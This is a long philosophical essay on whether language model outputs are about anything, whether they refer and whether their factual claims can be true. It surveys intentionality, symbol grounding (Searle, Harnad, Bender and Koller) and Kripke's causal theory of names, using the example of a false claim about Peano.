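# Intentionality in language model outputs and the reliability of their factual claims

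## What it is for a sentence to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a belief can be about icebergs and a book can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not themselves about anything. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over where this property comes from, mostly in human minds and speech. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new case. They write fluently about almost any subject, yet they learned mostly from text, with no body and little direct contact with what the text describes.

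Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the history of logic and it outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it in 1931. Giuseppe Peano was an older Italian mathematician, best known for his axioms of arithmetic. The chatbot's sentence raises four questions. Is it about Peano? Is it false, or is it meaningless text that looks like English? Did the model get something wrong? Who is responsible for the sentence if a student copies it into an essay?

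The example comes from Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, which compares it with two other cases. In one, ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like a sentence crediting Peano with the proof. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing, although a passer-by could read their trail as a sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen lean towards grouping the chatbot with Luke, because the words in its training text have a history that leads back to Peano, but they do not claim to have settled the matter. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, put the chatbot nearer the ants, because they argue that words have meaning only through a speaker's intentions and that models lack those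 intentions.

### Aboutness, reference and truth conditions

The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* finds three theses in the book's most famous passage. The first is that mental states such as loving, judging and hoping are directed at things other than themselves. The second is that their objects have what Brentano termed "intentional inexistence", an obscure phrase that covers at least the fact that one can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. The third is that all mental states and only mental states have this directedness, which would make it the mark of the mental.

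Intentionality is the property of being about something. Intentions have this property, but no more than beliefs, hopes and fears do. The words "intentionality" and "intention" are easy to confuse in debates about language models, where Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument does concern intentions.

Things other than minds can be about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the examples of a person's name; a belief about the weather in South Bend, Indiana; the blue line on a map that stands for the St. Joseph River; and the needle of a car's fuel gauge. The name "Zeus" is another example, since it purports to be about someone even though Zeus does not exist.

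Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the particular thing it picks out, as "Peano" picks out Peano. An expression contributes more to a sentence than its reference. In an example Speaks adapts from W. V. O. Quine, the animals with hearts are the same as the animals with kidneys, but saying that Dolly the sheep has a heart is different from saying that she has kidneys. Philosophers use "content" for what differs between the two sentences.

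A sentence's truth conditions are the ways the world has to be for the sentence to be true. "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" is true if and only if Peano proved that theorem. He didn't, so the sentence is false if it means what it seems to mean. A string can misdescribe a man only if it refers to him and attributes an act to him, and the ants' trail does neither.

### Original and derived intentionality

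Brentano's claim that only mental states have intentionality looks wrong if maps and fuel gauges are about things. Defenders of the claim usually distinguish original intentionality, which a thing has in its own right, from derived intentionality, which it gets from someone who writes, uses or interprets it. Tim Crane applies the distinction to books in *Intentionality* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), saying that their sentences are about things only because authors and readers interpret them. Likewise, the blue line on the map is connected to the river through the people who drew it and steer by it.

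Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, contrasts a thermometer with a belief and groups language models with the thermometer. When a thermometer shows 22°C, people take the reading to be about the temperature of the room. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. But someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" is mistaken if there is no dog, and the thought is about the yard whether or not anyone interprets it.

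Writers define original intentionality differently. For Speaks, a state has it if no other intentional phenomenon explains why the state is about something. Keshet, who prefers the word "intrinsic", also requires that the state mean something to the subject who has it. An internal state of a machine might meet Speaks's definition but not Keshet's, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it has original intentionality.

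### Why aboutness requires the possibility of error

A thermometer stuck at 22°C in a freezing room is wrong about the room's temperature. Calling it wrong means holding it to a standard, because physically the display is just what a broken sensor produces. A theory of aboutness has to explain where that standard comes from.

The simplest theory, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it, cannot account for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Joan, whose belief that there is a cat nearby is usually caused by a cat but on one occasion is caused by a small fox. Joan is surely mistaken. On the simple theory she isn't, because the fox is now among the causes of that type of belief, so the belief means "a cat or a small fox is present". Every would-be error becomes part of the content in the same way. A state that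 could never be wrong about cats would not be about cats in particular, but would only be an effect of whatever caused it.

The philosopher Fred Dretske similarly distinguished indication from representation. A state indicates a cat only when a cat is there, so only representations can be false. A correlation between a language model's internal state and a fact, however close, therefore does not by itself make the state about that fact. Many theorists derive the missing standard of correctness from the state's function, meaning what evolution, learning or training selected it to do.

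An artefact's users often set the standard for what counts as an error. Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) gives the example of a coin tester in an American drinks machine, which enters a certain physical state when someone inserts a US quarter. The tester cannot distinguish quarters from the quarter-balboas that American mints struck for Panama from the same metal stock between 1966 and 1984. In the United States, accepting a balboa is an error. If the machine is shipped to Panama to collect balboas, accepting a US quarter becomes the error, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks Jerry Fodor and John Searle would agree about the machine but insist that people are different, because there is a further fact about what a person's thought means. Dennett denies that there is such a fact. On his view, people have no original intentionality either, so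 calling a chatbot's aboutness "merely derived" marks no deep contrast with ours.

The coin tester also helps to separate the question of whether the sentence about Peano is false from the question of whether the model got something wrong. If a program designed to invent wrong answers for a multiple-choice logic quiz outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", the sentence is still false, but the program has worked as intended.

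### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that is at first the same in every context. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, weighted by relevance. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". These changing vectors, or activations, are the model's internal states.

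At the end the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in text that often runs to trillions of words. To generate text, such as the sentence about Peano, the system picks a likely token, appends it to the input and repeats.

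A pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on sample exchanges, and then on people's rankings of its responses, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Success at predicting text depends on what somebody wrote, whereas the accuracy of an answer depends on how the world is, and several theories of what a model's states are about treat that difference as important. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that, because a model learned by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does.

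Many chatbots now also use retrieval and tools. In retrieval, the system looks up documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. Tools include web search and programs that run code. A chatbot with search may have a page about Gödel in its input when it produces the sentence about Peano.

Researchers study a model's internal states with two main methods. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some feature of a sentence from the model's activations, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry that information, though the model may not use it.

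In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations to see whether the output changes as they predicted. If they erase the information about singular and plural and the model starts to produce verbs that don't agree with their subjects, they have evidence that the model was using that information.

Millière and Buckner point out that the two methods, even together, do not show that a state can be *incorrect* about the feature. Showing this requires a theory of what the state has the function of representing.

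### The string, the internal states and the speaker

Three things might have intentionality when a chatbot produces a sentence: the printed string, the internal states that led to it, and the system as a speaker that makes claims to people. Whether the sentence is about Peano and whether it is false are questions about the string. Whether the model got something wrong depends largely on its internal states and what they are for. Who is responsible for the sentence depends on whether the system is a speaker, in addition to the people who built and used it.

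A string can be about something even if the object that carries it has no internal states that track that thing and makes no claims to anyone. The Peano entry in a printed encyclopedia is about Peano in this way. The philosopher Grindrod argues that a model's words have truth conditions because of how the model maps its internal states onto the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies, by the same reasoning, that even if Grindrod is right, this does not justify attributing mental properties to the model. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself does.

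Internal states can have content even when the string produced is meaningless. A logician may be thinking about Peano while her cat types a meaningless string by walking across the keyboard. Having states with content also does not make something a speaker. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can give some of a model's states content about the world, but that having such states does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

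What a speaker refers to can differ from what her words refer to. In an example from Saul Kripke, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and remark that Jones is raking leaves. They have Smith in mind, but the name "Jones" still refers to Jones. So even if a chatbot were a speaker and had someone in mind, that would not determine whom its words were about.

With a chatbot, it is also unclear what would count as the speaker. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that one name and one "I" can cover model weights, retrieved memories, system prompts, search processes and several separate model calls, so anyone who infers a mental state from the text has to specify which of these is supposed to have it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that the speaker is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation,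 with "quasi-beliefs" rather than full beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers a rival view that ties the mind to the model together with a persona, a stable character that appears across many conversations. On that view, one mind could credit Peano in one conversation and Gödel in another at the same moment. The paper finds this strange but no worse than a person believing different things at different times. Keeling and Street (2026) address the prior question of whether the characters that models simulate have beliefs at all. Jonathan Birch denies that they do.

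None of the three implies consciousness. A map, for example, can be about a river without being conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that having internal states that are about something implies consciousness, and Millière and Buckner hold that a system built on a language model might have some limited form of agency without being conscious. Someone who agrees with Brentano that only minds have original intentionality could infer a mind from a state that has it, and Crane finds it hard to imagine one without the other. But this inference needs Brentano's additional premise, which philosophers who trace aboutness to non-mental causal patterns reject, and inferring conscious experience from a mind would need another.

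### Reliability

A model's reliability on a given kind of question is the share of its factual claims that are true. If a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about who proved which theorem and 940 of the answers are true, its reliability on such questions is 94 per cent. Its reliability may be far lower on questions about the votes of a town council. Psychologists often use "reliability" to mean consistency, as when a test gives the same person the same score twice. A model can be consistent in this sense and still give false answers, for example by wrongly crediting Peano with the incompleteness proof every time.

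Meaning does not guarantee reliability. Luke's message is meaningful, but he would be an unreliable source on the history of logic. It is less obvious whether reliability requires meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model's outputs literally mean nothing, but they accept that people can use them to gain true beliefs and even knowledge. On their view, the output strictly contains no true or false claims, but one can still count the claims that a competent reader would take the sentences to make. Counted this way, the chatbot from the example would still score 94 per cent.

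## The case that text alone, without senses or a body, gives no meaning

One reason to think a chatbot's sentences mean nothing is that the model learned from text, without seeing or touching what the text describes. Three thought experiments support this view. They address different questions, although people often treat them as versions of one argument. John Searle's is about understanding, Stevan Harnad's is about how symbols get their meaning, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's is about what anyone could learn from text.

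### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program could output the sensible answer, "no", although that isn't in the story. Searle opposed "strong AI", his term for the view that such a program literally understands the story.

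He imagined himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out when other characters come in, and they identify characters only by shape. The people outside call the incoming characters a story and questions, and call what he passes out answers, but he does not know this. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. The argument is then:

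1. Running a program is manipulating symbols by rules that identify them only by shape.
2. Searle could run any program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word of Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that Searle lacks.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument depends on the premise that the computer has nothing relevant that the man lacks. According to the systems reply, which Searle associates with Berkeley, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and this system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that the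 only reason to think the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He says that on the same grounds his stomach might understand things, since one can describe it as processing information.

The point about memorising is not decisive, because it assumes that a man who contains a system must understand whatever the system understands, and a defender of the systems reply will deny that. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett quotes Searle as insisting that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett objects that nobody said they did, because the reply was about the whole system. Searle has a stronger argument when he asks for an independent reason to believe that the system understands. But his own evidence that it doesn't is what the man would tell us, which is evidence about the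 man rather than the system.

Searle later restated the argument without the room. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of lecture notes on the later article, gives the premises that programs are purely syntactic, that minds have contents, and that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The argument for the last premise is that the same formal system can be interpreted in endlessly many ways. The symbols in Schank's program could stand for restaurants and hamburgers, or for moves in a game, so the rules alone do not determine what the symbols are about. However, a real computer also has a history and causal connections to things around it, and these might determine what its symbols are about.

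The robot reply, from Yale, adds such connections by supposing that the computer controls a robot with a camera and arms. Searle remarks that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough. He then imagines himself in the robot's control room. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more Chinese characters. In his view, the robot has no intentional states.

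Searle holds that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, which brains produce through their causal powers as plants carry out photosynthesis through theirs. Martians made of different stuff might have it too, which he considers an empirical question. He agrees that machines can think, because he regards people as machines. But he denies that anything thinks *solely* because it runs a program, even one that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He argues that a man could run that simulation by opening and closing valves in water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The same reasoning would apply to a language model, since a person with enough time could do its arithmetic by hand.

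Searle does not say which of the brain's causal powers matter, so nobody can check whether a computer chip has them. If his argument works, it also works equally well against a program with cameras and microphones, so anyone who thinks language models lack meaning because they are limited to text needs a different argument.

### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains unknown characters with more unknown characters. Learning a second language this way would be very hard, though cryptologists have done something similar with ancient languages because they already had a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks that learning Chinese as a *first* language this way would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic program is in the same position as that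 first-language learner.

1. A purely symbolic system has only symbols and rules for manipulating them by shape.
2. Everything it can look up relates symbols to other symbols.
3. Relations among symbols cannot give them meaning unless some of the symbols get meaning from another source.
4. Therefore, the symbols have no meaning in the system itself, and any meaning they seem to have comes from the people who interpret them.

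This argument depends on the premise that definitions must end in something other than more definitions. Harnad holds that they end in the senses. A person learns to recognize horses and stripes from the shapes they cast on the retina, and attaches the words "horse" and "stripes" to those abilities. Once someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can identify the first zebra she sees. Most words can therefore get their meaning from other words. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, Harnad reports that about 1,000 words grounded directly in the senses would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary.

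This gives Harnad an answer to the objection that blind people learn a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. He says they can because they have already grounded enough words through their other senses, whereas ChatGPT has grounded none. But he thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot, able to recognise and handle the things its words refer to, "would have a shot at it". Harnad presents the Chinese room as an instance of the symbol grounding problem, but he would accept as grounded a robot that Searle would dismiss.

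Harnad's 1990 argument was about programs that manipulate discrete symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he gave them the job of connecting names to sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a language model's vectors are not arbitrary in the way classical symbols are, since patterns of word use shape them. They still think the worry applies, because a vector derived from text seems related only to other vectors, and they call this the vector grounding problem. Harnad replies in the Skywritings post that vector algebra is also manipulation of arbitrary symbols. Both sides therefore agree that replacing symbols with vectors does not supply a connection to the world.

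### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller published their thought experiment in 2020. As Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself.

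1. The octopus, like a model trained only on text, has access only to linguistic form, meaning the signals and the patterns among them.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something else, which Bender and Koller take to be what speakers intend to communicate.
3. Nobody can learn this relation from form alone.
4. Therefore, neither the octopus nor the model learns what the messages mean.

The crucial claim is that nobody can learn the relation from form alone, and because this is a claim about learning, it suggests a test. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked a question about concrete objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible answers to such questions.

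That is strong evidence against the prediction as it applies to language models. It is weaker evidence about the octopus, which has read only two people's messages, while a model's training text includes many descriptions of levers, ropes and coconuts. It also does not refute the claim about meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière tell a version in which the castaways might never notice the switch, and many readers will still feel that the octopus has no idea what "coconut" means. Searle assumed perfect answers from the start. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, even treat language models' success on the Turing test as proof that a system can predict language very well without grounding.

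Still, the success of later models weakens the octopus argument. If failing to explain a catapult would have been evidence that the octopus had not learned meanings, then explaining one well must be some evidence that it had. Anyone who now says that performance is irrelevant can no longer use the catapult example as support and has to rely on the premise that meaning cannot be learned from form alone.

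Coelho Mollo and Millière challenge that premise, arguing that the things people describe leave traces in the form of their language. Stories tend to give events in the order in which they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and words for closely related things tend to occur close together. So a learner who has only form has some information about the things described, though perhaps not enough to tell which thing a given word refers to. And if words can inherit their reference from earlier speakers, the octopus's "coconut" may refer to coconuts no matter how little the octopus has learned.

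### Whether sensory data would help

If the problem is a lack of sensory experience, the obvious remedy is to train models on images and sound. Whether this would work depends on what "grounding" means, and Coelho Mollo and Millière find five uses of the word.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world it is about | "Paris" and the city |
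| Sensorimotor | A word's representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the sight of a pitch |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' ways of using a word | Asking someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | An expression and a store of information | Symptoms and the medical rules in a diagnostic program |

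Coelho Mollo and Millière single out referential grounding because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to other representations. When a chatbot looks up "Peano" in a database, for example, it links the name to an entry, but something must also make the entry about Peano. When two speakers settle how they are using the name, they rely on thoughts that are already about him. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may come entirely from the inferences they permit. This exception doesn't extend to "Peano" or "coconut", because those words name things and "and" does not.

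It is less obvious that sensorimotor grounding has the same limitation, since a picture of a dog seems closer to a dog than the word does. An early version of their paper describes a thought experiment in which a device called a "sensorigraph" records people's sensations over whole lifetimes, and a model, the S-model, is trained on the recordings. The S-model could link the word "dog" to an enormous number of recorded barks, smells and glimpses of fur, but each recording is one more representation. Linking "dog" to a recording of a bark does not explain why the recording is about a dog rather than a sound or a vibration of the eardrum. Also, no dog acts on the S-model while it trains, as a dog in the room acts on a person's eyes and ears.

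One could reply that sensory recordings resemble what they record. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that in that case the resemblance, not the link between word and recording, connects the recording to the world.

Harnad could accept much of this. In 1990 he wrote that a stored sensory image does not mean its object, any more than the image in a camera does. He requires an ability to recognise and handle the objects themselves, and the S-model cannot pick up an apple. The sensorigraph therefore challenges the idea that richer data is enough for meaning, but not yet the idea that having a body is enough.

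### Whether a body would help

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body is not enough either. They discuss SayCan, a real system in which a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the model's internal states, and whatever they represent, are the same as before it was connected to the robot. They hold that a body can contribute to grounding only if it changes how the model learns, as it does in some newer models trained on robots' actions.

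They also argue that a body is not necessary. Most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium, yet they can refer to it. They learned of it from others, as a language model does. Harnad would reply that people understand explanations of uranium because they learned words like "metal" and "heavy" by handling things, whereas a text-only model has no such base. The example shows that a speaker can refer to something without having encountered it, but not that a speaker could refer to things without having encountered anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model's complete dependence on human intermediaries makes it substantially different from the biological case.

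Some philosophers make living bodies more central than Harnad does. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, describes a cat hunting a mouse. The cat follows the mouse's position, speed and path, and its whole body is organised around the chase, without language. Cojocariu calls this connection "basic grounding", and thinks that a child has it with cats before she learns the word "cat", because she has seen and touched them and cared about what they did. The word then attaches to a pattern that those encounters left in her. On this view it is a mistake to ask how the word connects to cats, because the child was already connected to them. A language model has learned how people use the word but has had no encounters with cats for it to attach to.

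Cojocariu concludes that no test in language can detect grounding, since anything with a good enough command of language would pass it. This would explain why the coconut catapult was a poor test. It also means that the case against meaning from text alone has to rest on evidence from outside conversation, such as how animals behave and how children learn to speak. That evidence makes it plausible that contact with the world comes before language in animals and children, but it doesn't settle whether something with a very different history could come to refer in another way.

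Cojocariu's account also leaves a gap about factual claims, because basic grounding does not by itself explain how a sentence can be false. The cat's contact with the mouse involves no representations with truth conditions, and Cojocariu holds that content arises only when experience and public language come together. Cojocariu also objects that every definition of referential grounding, including Coelho Mollo and Millière's, is only more language. But a definition of digestion is also only language, and it can still be correct.

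Ma and Narayanan try to separate the need for contact with the world from the need for a body. They use "grounding" to mean giving symbols consistent meanings tied to things outside the symbols, and "embodiment" to mean being located in physical space. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and the ability to learn from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding but the other three do, because an agent needs outside feedback to tell better states from worse ones and to find out what its actions cause. But they think this feedback can come from a digital environment. Their example is a language model that works on the internet, writing its own tools and keeping its own files, with the goal of earning a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell small programs, see which ones made money and adjust its plans, with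 a person to handle identity checks.

They consider the objection that living things are intelligent because they must stay alive. They answer that survival is just one very difficult, long-running goal, and that a digital agent could have similarly difficult goals. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, since a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build, but they regard this as a practical obstacle.

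Their conclusion depends heavily on their definition of intelligence, as they acknowledge, and it does not directly concern what sentences are about. They also say that interaction solves the Chinese room problem, because an agent that acts gets feedback from the world. Searle's answer to the robot reply applies unchanged, since the feedback would reach the man in the room as more characters he can't read. Their argument has more force against Harnad. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message deals with the program itself, not just with someone's description of it. If direct contact grounds words, such an agent could ground "file" and "error" without grounding "apple".

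None of this would put the agent in contact with Peano, but Luke, the logic student who texted that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, never met him either. Luke's eyes and hands may be part of why he understands what a man is, or what it is to prove something. But they don't explain why his word "Peano" refers to that Italian mathematician, because he got the name from other people's words.

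## Reference inherited from the people who wrote the training text

Luke got the name "Peano" from somebody else's words, yet his text message said something false about Peano himself. The usual explanation of how people do this is the causal theory of names, which Saul Kripke set out in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Hilary Putnam developed a similar account of words for kinds of thing, such as "water" and "elm". If the theory is right about people, it may also apply to language models, because they learned mostly from text written by people who already used the names.

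### The causal theory of names

Kripke was arguing against the description theory, which holds that a name refers to whatever fits the information speakers associate with it. On that theory, "Peano" refers to Peano because he fits a description people associate with the name, such as "the Italian who published axioms for arithmetic in 1889". John Searle defended a flexible version in 1958. As Wheeler recounts in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Searle allowed one speaker to know Aristotle as Alexander's teacher and another only as the most famous philosopher from Stagira.

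The argument from ignorance is that people can refer to someone without knowing enough to pick him out. Many people know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which is true of many other men, but they still refer to Cicero when they use his name. The argument from error is that people can refer to someone even if what they believe about him is false. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein, not a true belief about whoever did invent it.

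Koch (2025) gives a similar case in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. Martha has been out of touch for years and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. She can then ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive. Her questions are about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false.

The causal theory explains these cases by the history of the name:

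1. Someone bestows the name, either in the presence of its bearer, as parents name a baby, or by a description.
2. Other people hear the name and take it up, intending to use it for the same person.
3. They pass it on in the same way, which creates a chain of use.
4. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to the original bearer, even if she can't say anything true about him.

In Kripke's example, a man hears of Richard Feynman in the marketplace. He knows that Feynman is a famous physicist but couldn't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist, and he has forgotten who mentioned him. He still refers to Feynman because the chain of communication leads back to Feynman. Kripke called this account a picture rather than a theory because he did not claim to give necessary and sufficient conditions for reference.

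Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both believe the same things about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each population has been talking about. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points at an elm and calls it a beech, she is wrong, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

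### From Luke to a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. That description fits Gödel. On the description theory, if Luke repeats the claim in a message, he should be making a true statement about Gödel, but he seems plainly to be making a false statement about Peano. Adding that Luke knows what people called the man doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that both logicians were known to their contemporaries as "Georg Kreisel", and that later writers renamed them "Peano" and "Gödel". Luke would still be referring to Peano.

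Now suppose that a language model trains on the same article and outputs the same claim. The argument is:

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of the name leads back to Peano.
2. Luke does not need true beliefs about Peano, experience of him or the ability to recognise him.
3. So a model's lack of these things does not prevent its word "Peano" from referring to Peano.
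4. If the model also belongs to that speech community, its word does refer to him.

The idea that reference is inherited is a reply to the claim that a model's words can't refer if the model was trained only on linguistic form. The strings in the training text have a history as well as a form, because people used them to talk about things. The model has no access to that history, but Luke has little access to the history of his own word either. He wrongly thinks it leads back to the person who proved incompleteness, and this mistake doesn't change whom he refers to.

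The argument leaves open whether a model belongs to a speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen cite the fact that chatbots converse in ordinary ways as initial evidence that it does. Membership might also require drawing ordinary inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason why that would be difficult for a model.

They also describe Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to exchange messages, and eventually sends "Get me out of here!" and the false claim about Peano. Most people would accept that Izzy was referring to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference, but weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is human and presumably intends to talk about whomever his correspondents mean.

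### Kripke's aardvark

In step 2 of the causal theory, Kripke thought that anyone who picks up a name must have a deferential intention, which means they must intend, at that moment, to keep using the name for whatever the person they learned it from was referring to. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he lacks this intention. His use of the name has a causal history that leads back to the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark, so a causal connection to earlier uses is not enough.

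Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Kripke carefully avoided causal vocabulary when describing how reference passes from one speaker to the next. On Ostertag's reading of Kripke, a present use of a name refers partly because of the speaker's intention. If models have no intentions, they meet only part of this requirement by using words that descend from human words.

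Whether language models can refer with names depends partly on what a speaker must intend. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the demanding requirement that a speaker intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, since Luke would then refer to Gödel. They find it more plausible that she must intend to refer to whoever the name refers to in her community. This intention could at most be implicit, because small children use names successfully without thinking explicitly about reference and communities. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have such an implicit intention, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

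Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models don't meet even the lighter requirement. Lucy, their version of Luke, forms a concept of Peano when she reads about him, and that concept later explains her use of his name. If she named a pet aardvark "Peano", a second concept would have to explain her use of the name for the pet. They deny that anything in a model explains its use of a name in this way, as part of a wider argument that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning.

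### Whether a model's design can replace the intention

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states and tries to show that the names they use still refer. He first distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People usually use names automatically, without forming an intention about whom the name stands for. So for later uses, it is enough that the speaker does not intend to use the name differently, and a system with no intentions meets this condition.

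Learning the name is harder because something has to connect the new user's practice with the old one. A deferential intention does this in people, and Koch argues that a model's design does it instead, because developers build models to go on using words as the training text uses them. Kripke wanted to exclude people who take a name and put it to a new use. On this account, a model can't do that on a whim as a person might.

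The reasoning is plausible, because the requirement had a purpose that something other than an intention might serve. But "can't" is too strong for current chatbots. If a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks for a week of meals for Napoleon, the reply will use the name for the aardvark, despite everything in the training text about the emperor. This need not damage the theory, because the user bestowed the name and the chatbot took it up from her, and Koch says that a chatbot could inherit a name's reference from a message within a single chat. But it means that the design preserves whichever use of a name the context makes relevant, which is not always the most common use in the training text.

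Green (2025) replied in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that this argument is needlessly controversial. He doubted that models use words "in just the same way" as people, since they learn by building vectors from word statistics and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch answered in a follow-up article, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* He said he meant only that developers build models to continue human practices of using names, by whatever mechanism. Somebody who can't perceive a thing, or can't apologise or give warnings, can still refer to people by name.

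Green's alternative uses J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, roughly the act of uttering words as words of a language, following its grammar. If a person who knows no Swahili says "Mbwa anabweka" and treats the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, "mbwa" still refers to dogs. By contrast, dust that settles in the shape of the same letters contains no words. Green concludes that because models are sensitive to grammar, they produce real words with their standard meanings.

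Koch objects that phatic acts need intentions too, since a cough that sounds like "go" is not an utterance of the word "go". This objection is weaker than it looks, because if a model's design can replace the intention to continue using a name, Green could say that it also replaces the intention to speak English. Koch's better objection concerns a speaker who makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" at random. If someone happens to have that name, the speaker has not referred to him, however good her grammar is. Reference requires a connection between the name and its bearer, which the chain of use provides.

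### Designers, communities and dominant sources

Wheeler accepts that chatbots' sentences can be true or false but denies that they join chains of use. In his view, training uses people's posts as data on which words follow which, not as sentences about anything, just as someone might use philosophy books to find out how often philosophers write "and". He partly supports this with ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence because they mostly repeat published accounts. The comparison with counting also understates what a model takes from the text. Someone counting "and" can ignore what the books are about, but what a model learns to output after "Peano" depends on what people wrote about Peano.

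Wheeler thinks the designers' intentions make the outputs meaningful. A thermostat's display can be true of a room's temperature because someone designed it to be, and designers built ChatGPT to produce true answers. Wheeler and his son, both named Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends automated messages to "SAMUEL". Each message is about one of them in particular, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind.

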